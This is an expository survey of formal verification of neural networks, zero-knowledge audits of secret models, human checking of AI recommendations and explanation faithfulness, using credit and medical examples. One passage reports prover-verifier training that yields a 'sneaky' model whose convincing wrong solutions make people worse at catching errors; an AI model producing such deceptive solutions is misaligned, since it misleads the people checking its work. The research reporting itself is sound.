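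The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest values each quantity could take. The lowest value of 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ is 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4 and the highest is 2.2 − 0.2 = 2.0. Similarly, *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 1.1 and 1.5. Both are always positive, so ReLU does not change them. The method therefore gives a range for *y* from 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1 to 2.0 − 1.1 = 0.9. Since this range includes negative numbers, interval arithmetic does not provide a proof.

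Yet no input produces −0.1, because *h*₁ = 1.4 requires *x*₁ = 0.9, while *h*₂ = 1.5 requires *x*₁ = 1.1. Interval arithmetic loses the information that both neurons share the same *x*₁. Neither ReLU changes its input here, so *y* is exactly (2*x*₁ − *x*₂) − (*x*₁ + *x*₂) = *x*₁ − 2*x*₂. This lies between 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so the specification holds.

Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. Its range always contains every output the model can produce, so it never proves anything false, but the range can be too wide to prove some things that are true. The −0.1 appears because the range is too wide, so it is not a counterexample.

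A tighter method describes each neuron by a linear formula in the inputs, which keeps track of the shared *x*₁. The formulas are exact in this example, but not when a neuron's input *z* can be either negative or positive, because ReLU bends at zero. The verifier then bounds the neuron's output between two lines. In an example from *FairQuant*, the input ranges from −1 to 1.8 and the output lies between 0.643*z* and 0.643*z* + 0.643. The error from this approximation can build up from layer to layer.

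Exact search removes the slack by treating *z* ≥ 0 and *z* ≤ 0 as separate cases, since the neuron is linear in each. Twenty such neurons could require checking just over a million combinations, so verifiers use branch and bound, which splits cases only where the bounds are too loose to settle the answer. Verifiers can also split the input ranges. If we cut the range of *x*₁ at 0.95 and 1.0, interval arithmetic gives *y* a lower limit of 0.05 in the first piece and 0.1 in the other two, which is now enough to prove the specification.

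*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. For one safety property, interval bounds proved none of 20 cases. A tighter approximation proved ten, taking less than a second per case on average. Exact search proved only eight, because it hit the 15-minute time limit on nine others.

Proving properties of a model will probably always be slow in some cases. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies monotonicity and counterfactual fairness (which requires that the protected attribute make no difference) as co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a violation is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly rule out violations in every network.

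What can be proved depends on the input range as well as the method. Within the ranges above, *y* always rises with *x*₁, but outside those ranges it can fall. When *x*₂ is 0.4 and *x*₁ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, *h*₁ stays at zero and *h*₂ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so *y* falls from −0.5 to −0.6. If *x*₁ were income, a raise would have lowered this applicant's score, even though the proof for the original range would still be valid.

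### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, on computers of equal cost. Each case consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (94%), proving the specification in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound. The table shows its results on six of the 24 sets of cases.

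| Task of the networks | Adjustable numbers per network | Time limit per case | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sorting messages to chatbots | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
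| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Larger photographs | 138 million | about 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94% depends on which cases the competition included, so it is not the chance that a verifier will succeed on a hospital's or lender's own network. Nearly a third of the cases come from the tiny message-sorting networks, and without them the share is 91%. On the other hand, the organizers of some image sets removed cases that were too easy. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition has 138 million adjustable numbers, but some of its cases allowed changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers, which are a small version of the design behind modern language models, are over a thousand times smaller than that network but were much harder to verify. They also classify only about 60% of photographs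 correctly.

One set of 60 cases used networks trained specifically to make robustness provable. At ε = 2/255, the best of these networks for small photographs classified 84% of the photographs correctly, and was both correct and provably robust on 66%. When the permitted change was four times larger, the figures for the same design fell to 57% and 35%. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 cases. The organizers had chosen most of the 60 because they were slow or unsolved in earlier runs.

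A verifier is software, so it may have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample; the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none and solved 3,108 cases, although its developers had written it in two months with an AI coding tool. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that people could exploit errors in earlier programs for certifying robustness. They also wrote such a program and proved its code correct.

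Counterexamples are easy to check, but accepting a claim that none exists usually means trusting the verifier. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to eventually require verifiers to write out their proofs so that separate programs can check them.

### Credit models and medical images

Credit models suit formal verification because they have few inputs and their specifications can cover every applicant. *Fairify* (2022) introduced a verifier for individual fairness and tested it on 25 real-world networks. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that the verifier proved none of them fair, finding counterexamples for 19 and reaching no verdict on the other six.

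A network fails if it treats even one pair unfairly, so these results don't show how common unfair treatment is. *FairQuant* instead calculates the share of possible inputs for which a network is provably fair. For one network trained on German credit data, it certified 32.67% of possible applicants in under ten seconds, while *Fairify* had certified none in 32 minutes. But "possible applicants" here means every combination of features the model accepts, and many of those combinations may not describe anyone who will ever apply.

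Zhang and Sun tried to build fairness in from the start. They took a nearly blank network that *Fairify*'s verifier could prove fair, then trained it while randomly changing the protected attribute in the training data, so that the attribute would be of little use for prediction. With ordinary training on the German credit data, changing an applicant's recorded gender changed the decision for 13% of test applicants. With their method it changed none, and accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 75.5% for ordinary training. But the nearly blank network was already 75.55% accurate before training, so results on this dataset are little evidence of whether a fair network can also learn.

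Zhang and Sun's results on health insurance claims are more convincing. The networks predicted which patients would die. Changing the recorded gender altered 36% of an ordinary network's predictions and none of theirs. Both networks were 80.7% accurate, while the one Zhang and Sun started from was 68% accurate. They describe their trained networks as proven fair, but their main theorem is about the expected effect of each training step, and they limit the chance of a deviation without ruling it out. This is a weaker guarantee than running a verifier on the finished network could provide.

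For credit scores, monotonicity matters for late payments as well as income. A payment that is 60 to 89 days late should hurt a borrower's score at least as much as one that is 30 to 59 days late. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) reports violations of this order in a model trained on public credit data. Such a model gives some borrowers a reason to pay later. Requiring monotonicity did not significantly change accuracy, and according to the paper, users would probably reject even the most accurate model if it were not monotonic.

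Ordinary training doesn't ensure monotonicity. In a side track of VNN-COMP 2026, verifiers checked 50 monotonicity specifications on the aircraft networks and found a counterexample to every one. Obtaining a proof therefore usually requires an extra step. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) adds a training penalty for breaking monotonicity and raises it until a verifier finds no violations. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) leaves the network unchanged and uses a verifier to correct its output at each prediction.

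Networks that read medical images are much harder to verify because the images have so many input values. The small photographs in the competition have 3,072, while a chest X-ray can have more than a million. Networks that outline the lungs on X-rays also produce an output for every pixel. Tumlin and colleagues use a probabilistic method for these networks, which they say are beyond exact verification.

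That method runs the network on thousands of randomly sampled inputs and uses the results to estimate a set that contains nearly all outputs. The program then checks whether this set satisfies the specification. In a demonstration on a network that detects objects in photographs, it used 9,230 samples per specification and took about two minutes. This gave 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of new inputs, sampled in the same way, would produce an output inside the set. This is a statistical claim, similar to the rule of three. Unlike a proof of robustness, it doesn't cover the worst input, which matters because an attacker would not choose inputs at random.

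### Proofs about a secret model

The verifiers above need the model's internal numbers, called weights, which lenders and software companies often treat as trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A lender could use one to show that its loan-scoring model was right on, say, 9,200 of 10,000 audit cases while keeping the weights secret.

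*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes how such an audit works. The company publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but the company can't later switch to different ones unnoticed. The company then runs the audit on the model and produces a proof that it calculated every step correctly with the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof at any time.

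Checking a calculation can be much faster than repeating it. Many of these systems translate the calculation into polynomials so that a false step makes two polynomials differ. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so comparing them at a few random points almost always reveals the error.

Researchers have adapted the idea to fairness. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) proves statistics about how a hidden model treats different groups. *FairProof* (2024) gives an applicant a margin and a proof that the decision would stay the same if her protected attributes changed in any way and her other features changed within that margin. *FairZK* (2025) measures fairness from the weights and a summary of the data, so it doesn't need to prove the output for each applicant separately. It took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million weights.

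Producing the proofs is slow. *zkComposer* (2026) measured a system that took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens (words or parts of words) of a language model's output. The same 192-core machine generated the output in less than a tenth of a second, about 1,600 times faster. Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. For a language model with 7 billion weights, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it.

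Proof times for image models have dropped to a level that an auditor might accept. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites one system that needed 88.3 seconds per image for a network with 15 million weights, and a later one that needs 2.2 seconds for the same type of network. An audit of 10,000 images would have taken more than ten days with the earlier system and would take about six hours with the later one. Proofs for a loan scorer with a few dozen features should take far less time. The largest AI models still require a prohibitive amount of computation, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offers such proofs.

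A zero-knowledge proof covers the calculation but not the data. If the lender selects the audit cases, it can choose easy ones, and the proof will still be valid. The proof also doesn't establish that the recorded outcomes are true, or that the lender uses the audited model for its actual decisions. To show that it uses the audited model, the lender would need to supply a proof with each decision, tied to the same commitment. A trusted auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can inspect both the model and the data at much lower cost, so the cryptography is most useful when the lender won't show its model to anyone.

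### The specification gap

All of these methods need a specification that a computer can evaluate. Proving that the chest-scan reader is correct would require specifying that, for every scan *x*, *f*(*x*) is "pneumonia" exactly when the patient has pneumonia. Whether the patient has pneumonia depends on what is in their lungs, not only on the pixels, and two patients with nearly identical scans may have different illnesses. If an exact formula for turning pixels into correct diagnoses existed, the hospital could use it in place of the model. Predicting repayment has the same problem, because repayment also depends on events after the application, such as losing a job.

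Verifiers can therefore prove that a model is stable or consistent, but not that its diagnosis is correct. If a model misses pneumonia on one scan, a proof of robustness shows that it also misses it on every nearly identical scan. The verifier can't detect the error, though a radiologist who looks at the scan again may. Similarly, a loan scorer that gives every applicant 500 points is robust, monotonic and individually fair, but it can't tell good borrowers from bad ones. Zhang and Sun use a network with the same kind of constant output, produced by setting every weight to zero, to prove that a fair starting point always exists.

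The changes covered by a specification can also differ from those that occur in practice. In the X-rays used by the COVID-19 models that relied on side markers, replacing one marker with another changes some pixels by far more than 1/255, so a model could be provably robust to tiny changes and still depend on the marker. The message-sorting networks in VNN-COMP receive 30 numbers that a language model has computed from each sentence. The proofs cover ranges of these numbers, but they don't establish that every harmless rewording of a sentence produces numbers within those ranges.

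Supporters of verification can accept all this and reply that an incomplete specification can still be useful. Nobody can write a formula for a good lending decision, but proving that a longer delay in payment never raises the score rules out a serious fault for every applicant, including those with rare combinations of features that no test set contains. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes a similar case. Of the techniques it covers, only neural network verification can establish whether any input in a declared set could change a model's output. Failed proofs are useful too, because a counterexample gives the lender a specific pair of applicants to investigate.

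This reply is convincing for lending, because the important faults are easy to state, the models are small enough to verify, and a proof covers everyone who might apply. It is weaker for diagnosis, where robustness proofs cover one scan at a time and mostly concern changes too small to matter to a doctor.

An engineer could write a more relevant specification for scans, such as requiring that the diagnosis stay the same whatever appears in the corner that holds the side marker. Proving this for a scan would rule out the marker as a shortcut on that scan. The proof would be harder than the competition's single-pixel proofs because a marker covers many pixels and each could take any brightness. The engineer would also have to suspect beforehand that the model relies on the marker.

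## When can a person check a single recommendation?

A radiologist who sees "83% probability of pneumonia" beside a patient's scan has to accept or reject that one output. Even if the system did well in testing, she can't know from that whether this output is one of its mistakes. Developers often add an explanation, hoping it will help her decide. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that for this purpose it matters little whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

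Fok and Weld's argument concerns cases in which an AI recommends something and a person makes the final decision. The aim is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. If the AI is better than the person, the person will improve simply by deferring to it, but the two together will do no better than the AI alone. Fok and Weld found several studies in which explanations may have only encouraged people to defer.

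### Mazes and certificates

Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding a path may mean exploring many dead ends, but the time to check one grows only with its length.

Fok and Weld compare the drawn path to what computer scientists call a certificate, a piece of evidence that makes an answer quick to check. Their example is coloring a network of points joined by lines, using three colors, so that no line joins two points of the same color. No known method can quickly determine, for every large network, whether such a coloring exists, but anyone can check a finished coloring by looking at each line once. The counterexamples that formal verifiers produce are also certificates.

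A certificate may be able to confirm an answer but not refute it. If the drawn path crosses a wall, the AI's evidence is bad, but the maze may still have a path. A certificate's usefulness also depends on the exact question. If the maze has three exits and the AI names the nearest, Fok and Weld expect that drawing the path to that exit would help very little, because the person would need the shortest paths to all three to compare them.

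Unlike the drawn path, most explanations of AI decisions don't let a person check the answer. A common kind, feature attribution, gives each input a number for its share in the output. A loan scorer might attribute most of a refusal to missed payments and the rest to low income. The loan officer can confirm that the applicant missed the payments, but not that she would fail to repay this loan. Similarly, if a system recommends a sepsis treatment and lists the patient's blood pressure as its main reason, the doctor can confirm the blood pressure but not that the treatment is right. The reasons can be plausible even when the answer is wrong. If the system gives a bad reason for a right answer, the doctor may wrongly reject the answer or, at best, have to work out the case from scratch.

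Fok and Weld accept that an explanation sometimes exposes a serious error, as when a system for diagnosing lung cancer highlights something outside the lung, but they think such cases are rare.

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important because people often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards. The justification does not describe how they found the answer, but others may still be able to use it to check the answer. The full list of weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful but practically useless for checking one output. This argument applies to a single, isolated decision. They add that faithful explanations may help people learn an AI's weaknesses over time, which matters to a radiologist who uses the same system every day. Faithful explanations can also help engineers debug a model and auditors inspect it.

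### How much checking can add

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and a person working alone is right in 75. An explanation exposes 15 of the AI's 20 errors. The person accepts the other 85 answers, of which 80 are right, and solves the 15 exposed cases herself. If she gets 75% of those right, the pair's total is

80 + 15 × 0.75 = 91.25.

Now suppose the explanation does not help her tell right answers from wrong ones, so the answers she overrides are no more likely to be wrong than the rest. If she overrides 40 of them, the pair gets 60 × 0.80 + 40 × 0.75 = 78 right. Overriding none gives 80 and overriding all of them gives 75, so the pair can't do better than the AI alone.

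The figure of 91 is optimistic, because cases the AI gets wrong may be hard for people too. If she solved only 40% of the exposed cases, the pair would get 86. False alarms would also lower the total. If she solved the exposed cases at her usual 75% but also rejected ten correct answers and redid them with the same accuracy, the total would be about 89.

If a person can always tell when an AI's recommendation is correct, even an AI that is usually wrong can improve her accuracy. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10% of the time, working with a person who is right 80% of the time. If she always recognizes the AI's correct answers, she gets those 10 cases in 100 and 80% of the other 90, which raises her total from 80 to 82. This calculation leaves out cases where the two reach an answer that neither proposed at first, a possibility that *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity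 in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out.

### Twenty-nine comparisons

Fok and Weld tested their theory against 29 comparisons from published studies. They judged that the explanations let people check the AI's answer in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance. The tasks in those five were trivia questions, questions answerable from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations.

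Of the other 24 comparisons, 21 showed no complementary performance, including one on lending and one on sepsis treatment. In the remaining three, the person and the AI together did better than either alone, but they also did so when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The explanations may therefore have added nothing.

This pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already available and had no separate measure of how easy each explanation was to check. The five successes also come from tasks with definite answers, so the type of task may explain the results just as well as the type of explanation. Fok and Weld would partly agree. They cite psychological research on groups solving puzzles, in which one member with the right answer is enough if she can demonstrate it to the others, and they class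 loan decisions among tasks that may have no demonstrable answer.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions. This fits Fok and Weld's view that most explanations don't allow checking, but explanations could also fail to help for other reasons.

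Guo and colleagues also prove that a perfectly rational person who has all the model's inputs and its output gains nothing from an explanation. The explanation is computed from those inputs and that output, so it adds no information about the patient or applicant. Similarly, someone with unlimited time could find the path through the maze without being shown it. An explanation can therefore help only by making up for people's limited time or skill. But Guo and colleagues describe ways it could do this without directly revealing the right answer, such as by helping a doctor make better use of a scan. If so, the claim that an explanation helps "only so far as it lets the person verify the answer" is too strong.

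In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested worked solutions to competition mathematics problems, which ought to be nearly ideal explanations for checking. Nineteen students judged whether a language model's answers were right. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the solution. The gap is about four judgments out of 152, so it could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the solutions helped. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the students could already judge the answers for themselves. When AI judges had to respond without reasoning first, seeing the solutions raised their accuracy from 55% to 85%. Both results make sense if an explanation helps mainly by doing work that the reader can't or won't do.

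Zhu and colleagues then used AI judges to measure how well different models' solutions expose errors. Their measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge that accepts everything does no better than chance. It also gives equal weight to answers that were easy and hard to judge without the solution. More accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers came with more convincing solutions. Rewording the solutions didn't help, but adding outside information did, such as a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem.

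### Citations in medical answers

Language models that answer medical questions often cite sources. A citation can make an answer faster to check, because finding the right passage in a guideline can take a long time, while reading it takes seconds. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the patient and the decision. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study, some doctors described checking AI answers by gut feeling and others by the reliability of the cited sources, though a reliable source may still not support the claim.

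Early results were poor. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 1,200 questions. Depending on the model, between about 50% and 90% of the answers contained at least one statement that none of the cited sources supported. Models without web access often invented the web addresses of their sources. GPT-4 with web search avoided this problem, but its sources still did not support around 30% of its statements.

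The newest figures come from *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave 14 models 222 invented clinical questions and the relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim, so that a doctor could check the claim without opening the guideline. An AI judge decided whether the quotations alone supported every detail of the claim. On a sample of 70 cases, it agreed closely with two of the researchers. The table shows the results for six of the models.

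| Model | Claims with an accurate quotation | Claims that the quotations fully support | Claims with full support somewhere in the text provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

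Most models quote accurately, but the quotation often supports only part of the claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin for a pregnant patient, starting at 12 weeks. The quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but not the starting time. As the last column shows, the missing evidence was usually in the text the model had read. So the claim may be right, but the doctor can't confirm it from the quotation. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to support every point, most improved, but some claims were still only partly supported.

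These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a short quotation has to meet a stricter standard than a whole web page. The test was also close to a best case, since the answers were always in the guidelines. A guideline can be out of date, so even a fully supported claim may be wrong.

### Do citations help doctors catch errors?

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

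This was not complementary performance. The published counts imply that the AI's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better by accepting all of its answers. Their final answers were right in 31 decisions where the AI was wrong, and wrong in 67 where it was right.

The physicians' judgments of the sources were somewhat informative. When most of those rating a question thought a source supported the AI's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Physicians who were wrong at first adopted a correct AI answer in 77% of cases if they saw support for it and in 34% if they didn't. But apparent support also made wrong answers persuasive. Physicians who were right at first resisted a wrong AI answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for it, but in only 8 of 23 when they did.

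Those last numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their own answers may have been more inclined to see support for the AI's. No group saw the AI's answers without sources, so the study can't show how much the citations contributed.

Fok and Weld could reply that these citations did not allow real checking. That is plausible, but their theory can't be refuted if its defenders decide which explanations are checkable only after seeing the results. Researchers would have to measure checkability beforehand, which is difficult. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American physicians to compare answers from four AI tools. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 100% is perfect, was 23–38% for accuracy and most other qualities, but only 9% for which answer was easier to verify. About two-thirds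 of the physicians were assigned to see the answers without citations, which probably made verifiability harder to judge.

The difficulty has legal consequences, because US rules on clinical software depend partly on whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Clinicians' trust in a recommendation is a poor measure of whether they can check it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a method that splits an answer into single facts and links each to a source, and cites a randomized study in which this presentation increased clinicians' trust. That increase is an improvement only if clinicians don't also trust wrong answers more.

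### Training models to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to produce solutions that others can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became so strange that people given 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging them.

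They then trained two models against each other. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger prover was rewarded when the verifier accepted its solutions, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. The researchers repeated this over several rounds, each time training the verifier on the prover's latest solutions. Ideally, the verifier would accept every correct solution from the helpful prover (completeness) and reject every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind (soundness).

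The training's effects carried over to people, although no people took part in it. Over the rounds of training, people checking solutions under a time limit became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful ones. They became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky ones, though that result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at deceiving people. The training also lowered accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The checkable model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be right.

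Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the tax by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution in a checkable form while keeping the answer. Accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after, while their own version of the original method reached only 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translation does not have to show how the first model reached its answer, so it could be the kind of explanation that Fok and Weld defend, which helps people check an answer whether or not the explanation is faithful.

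Training a model to get right answers doesn't reliably produce reasoning that can be checked. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small language model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They removed the final answer from its reasoning, then gave the reasoning to a second model and asked it to work out the answer, with and without seeing the question. If the reasoning is complete, seeing the question should make no difference. On 17 of the 40 kinds, training made the reasoning less complete by this measure. Adding rewards for complete reasoning, and for reasoning that the model uses, corrected this without reducing accuracy.

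All three methods used problems with definite answers. A lender could supply past loans with known outcomes, but Fok and Weld point out that two applicants with identical records may receive the same prediction, and then one repays and the other defaults. A loan officer could not use any explanation based on those records to accept the prediction for one applicant and reject it for the other.

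## Is the explanation true of the model?

An engineer who suspects that the model relies on side markers needs a faithful explanation, one that describes how the model reached its answer. So does an applicant who asks why a lender refused her. A radiologist who only wants to check one answer may not need one. Explanations come in several forms, and each describes something different about the model, so each needs a different test of whether it is true.

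### Dividing a score among the features

Feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output, is easy for the lender's points score. Suppose an applicant earns 10,000 dollars and has missed two payments, so she has 500 + 10 − 60 = 450 points. Someone who earns 45,000 dollars and has missed none has 545. Income accounts for 35 points of the 95-point gap, and missed payments account for the other 60.

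Each feature's share of the points score is clear because the score only adds and subtracts points. In most black-box models, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so people usually divide the output among the features with the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players.

The method needs a reference, such as an average applicant. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when the features in a set *S* have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference values. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

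φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*.

The right-hand bracket is the change in output when feature *i* switches from the reference value to the applicant's value, after the features in *S* have switched. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of all switching orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. So feature *i*'s share is the average change in output when it switches, taken over every order in which the features can be switched one at a time. The shares always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the reference output.

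For example, if a model with two features computes the score *f* = *a* × *b*, an applicant with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 scores 6. The features can be switched from their reference values to the applicant's in two orders, and each order counts for half. The reference (1, 1) scores 1. Switching *a* first raises the score to 2, and switching *b* then raises it to 6. In the other order, switching *b* raises the score from 1 to 3, and switching *a* raises it from 3 to 6. The table gives the results for this reference and for (0, 0).

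| Reference | Change from *a* if first | Change from *a* if second | Share of *a* | Change from *b* if first | Change from *b* if second | Share of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The two features matter equally when the applicant is compared with (0, 0), but *b* matters more when the same model is used to compare the same applicant with (1, 1). Both results correctly describe how the applicant differs from a particular reference, so a lender that gives each feature's share without the reference has left out part of the reason.

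Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) point out in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that US guidance lets a lender choose whether to compare a refused applicant with the average of all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

The number of sets grows quickly with the number of features and exceeds a billion at thirty. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) gives short explicit formulas for credit models in which features interact only in twos or threes, as *a* and *b* do. For other models, lenders mostly use SHAP, a software package that calculates the values quickly and exactly for some types of model and estimates them from samples for the rest. The main alternative, LIME, runs the model on slightly altered copies of the application, fits a simple linear model to the results, and reports the linear model's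 weights.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. The applicant with 450 points needed 520, and would have reached it with an income of 80,000 dollars, or with an income of 20,000 dollars and no missed payments. Counterfactuals are the easiest kind of explanation to test, because anyone who can run the model can enter the altered application and check the result.

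A refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, and someone has to choose among them. The natural choice is the smallest change, but finding it requires deciding how many dollars of income count as much as one missed payment. A counterfactual may also be true of the model but useless to the applicant, for example if it depends on her not having missed a past payment.

A counterfactual also does not identify what supported the model's actual decision. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of language models on clinical cases, distinguishes faithful explanations from valid counterfactuals. A faithful explanation cites the facts that support the current answer, while a valid counterfactual describes a realistic change that would make a different answer more appropriate. A model may be good at producing one and bad at producing the other.

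### Explanations that come with a proof

An abductive explanation is a set of input values that is enough to fix the output, whatever the other inputs are. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, give the standard definition. If the model κ gives the output *c* for the input *v*, a set of features *X* is an abductive explanation when

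for every possible input *x*, if *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* in *X*, then κ(*x*) = *c*,

and when no feature can leave *X* without breaking this guarantee.

For the applicant with 450 points, the income of 10,000 dollars alone guarantees refusal, because even with no missed payments she would have had only 510. The two missed payments alone do not, because an income of 80,000 dollars would have made up for them. Her income is therefore the whole abductive explanation, although the missed payments lowered her score more. A letter that listed missed payments as the main reason would be faithful by the Shapley measure, but she might conclude that paying on time would have got her the loan.

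One decision can have several abductive explanations. Cuartas Granada and colleagues study finite automata, simple machines that read a string of characters and accept or reject it. One of their automata accepts the string "bbbbb", and either the first two letters or the third letter alone is enough to guarantee that. If a user has to see a single answer, Cuartas Granada and colleagues suggest listing all the minimal explanations and reporting how often each feature appears in them. They also prove that some automata need exponentially many internal states even though every abductive explanation of their decisions is short, so even a simple kind of system can be easier to follow through such explanations than through its own steps.

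Guaranteeing that a set of values is enough to determine the output takes a lot of computation, because a computer has to prove that no input with those values gets a different output. This is a formal verification problem. A common procedure starts with all the features and tries to drop each in turn, which requires one proof per feature. A small loan scorer needs about 30 proofs, which is practical, but a chest X-ray needs about a million, and even a single proof on a far smaller image is already difficult for verifiers. Listing every minimal explanation can take much longer, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of features.

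The explanation may also have to include extra features just to rule out imaginary applicants, because the proof covers every combination of inputs.

### Tests of faithfulness

Abductive and counterfactual explanations are precise enough to be clearly true or false. Attributions, such as "Income, 35", are harder to judge. The arithmetic is correct, but people take the number as a measure of how much the model relied on income. Researchers have devised several tests of whether the model relied on it to that extent.

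In a deletion test, the researcher removes features from the input, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts with an empty input and adds the same features back. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change quickly in both.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such tests can contradict each other. Let *s* be the model's score for its own answer, and let *R* be the set of features that the explanation picks out. Two common measures are

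comprehensiveness = *s*(all features) − *s*(all features except *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(all features) − *s*(only *R*).

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the inputs that matter should lower the model's score. It should also have a low sufficiency figure, because those inputs alone should be enough to produce roughly the same score.

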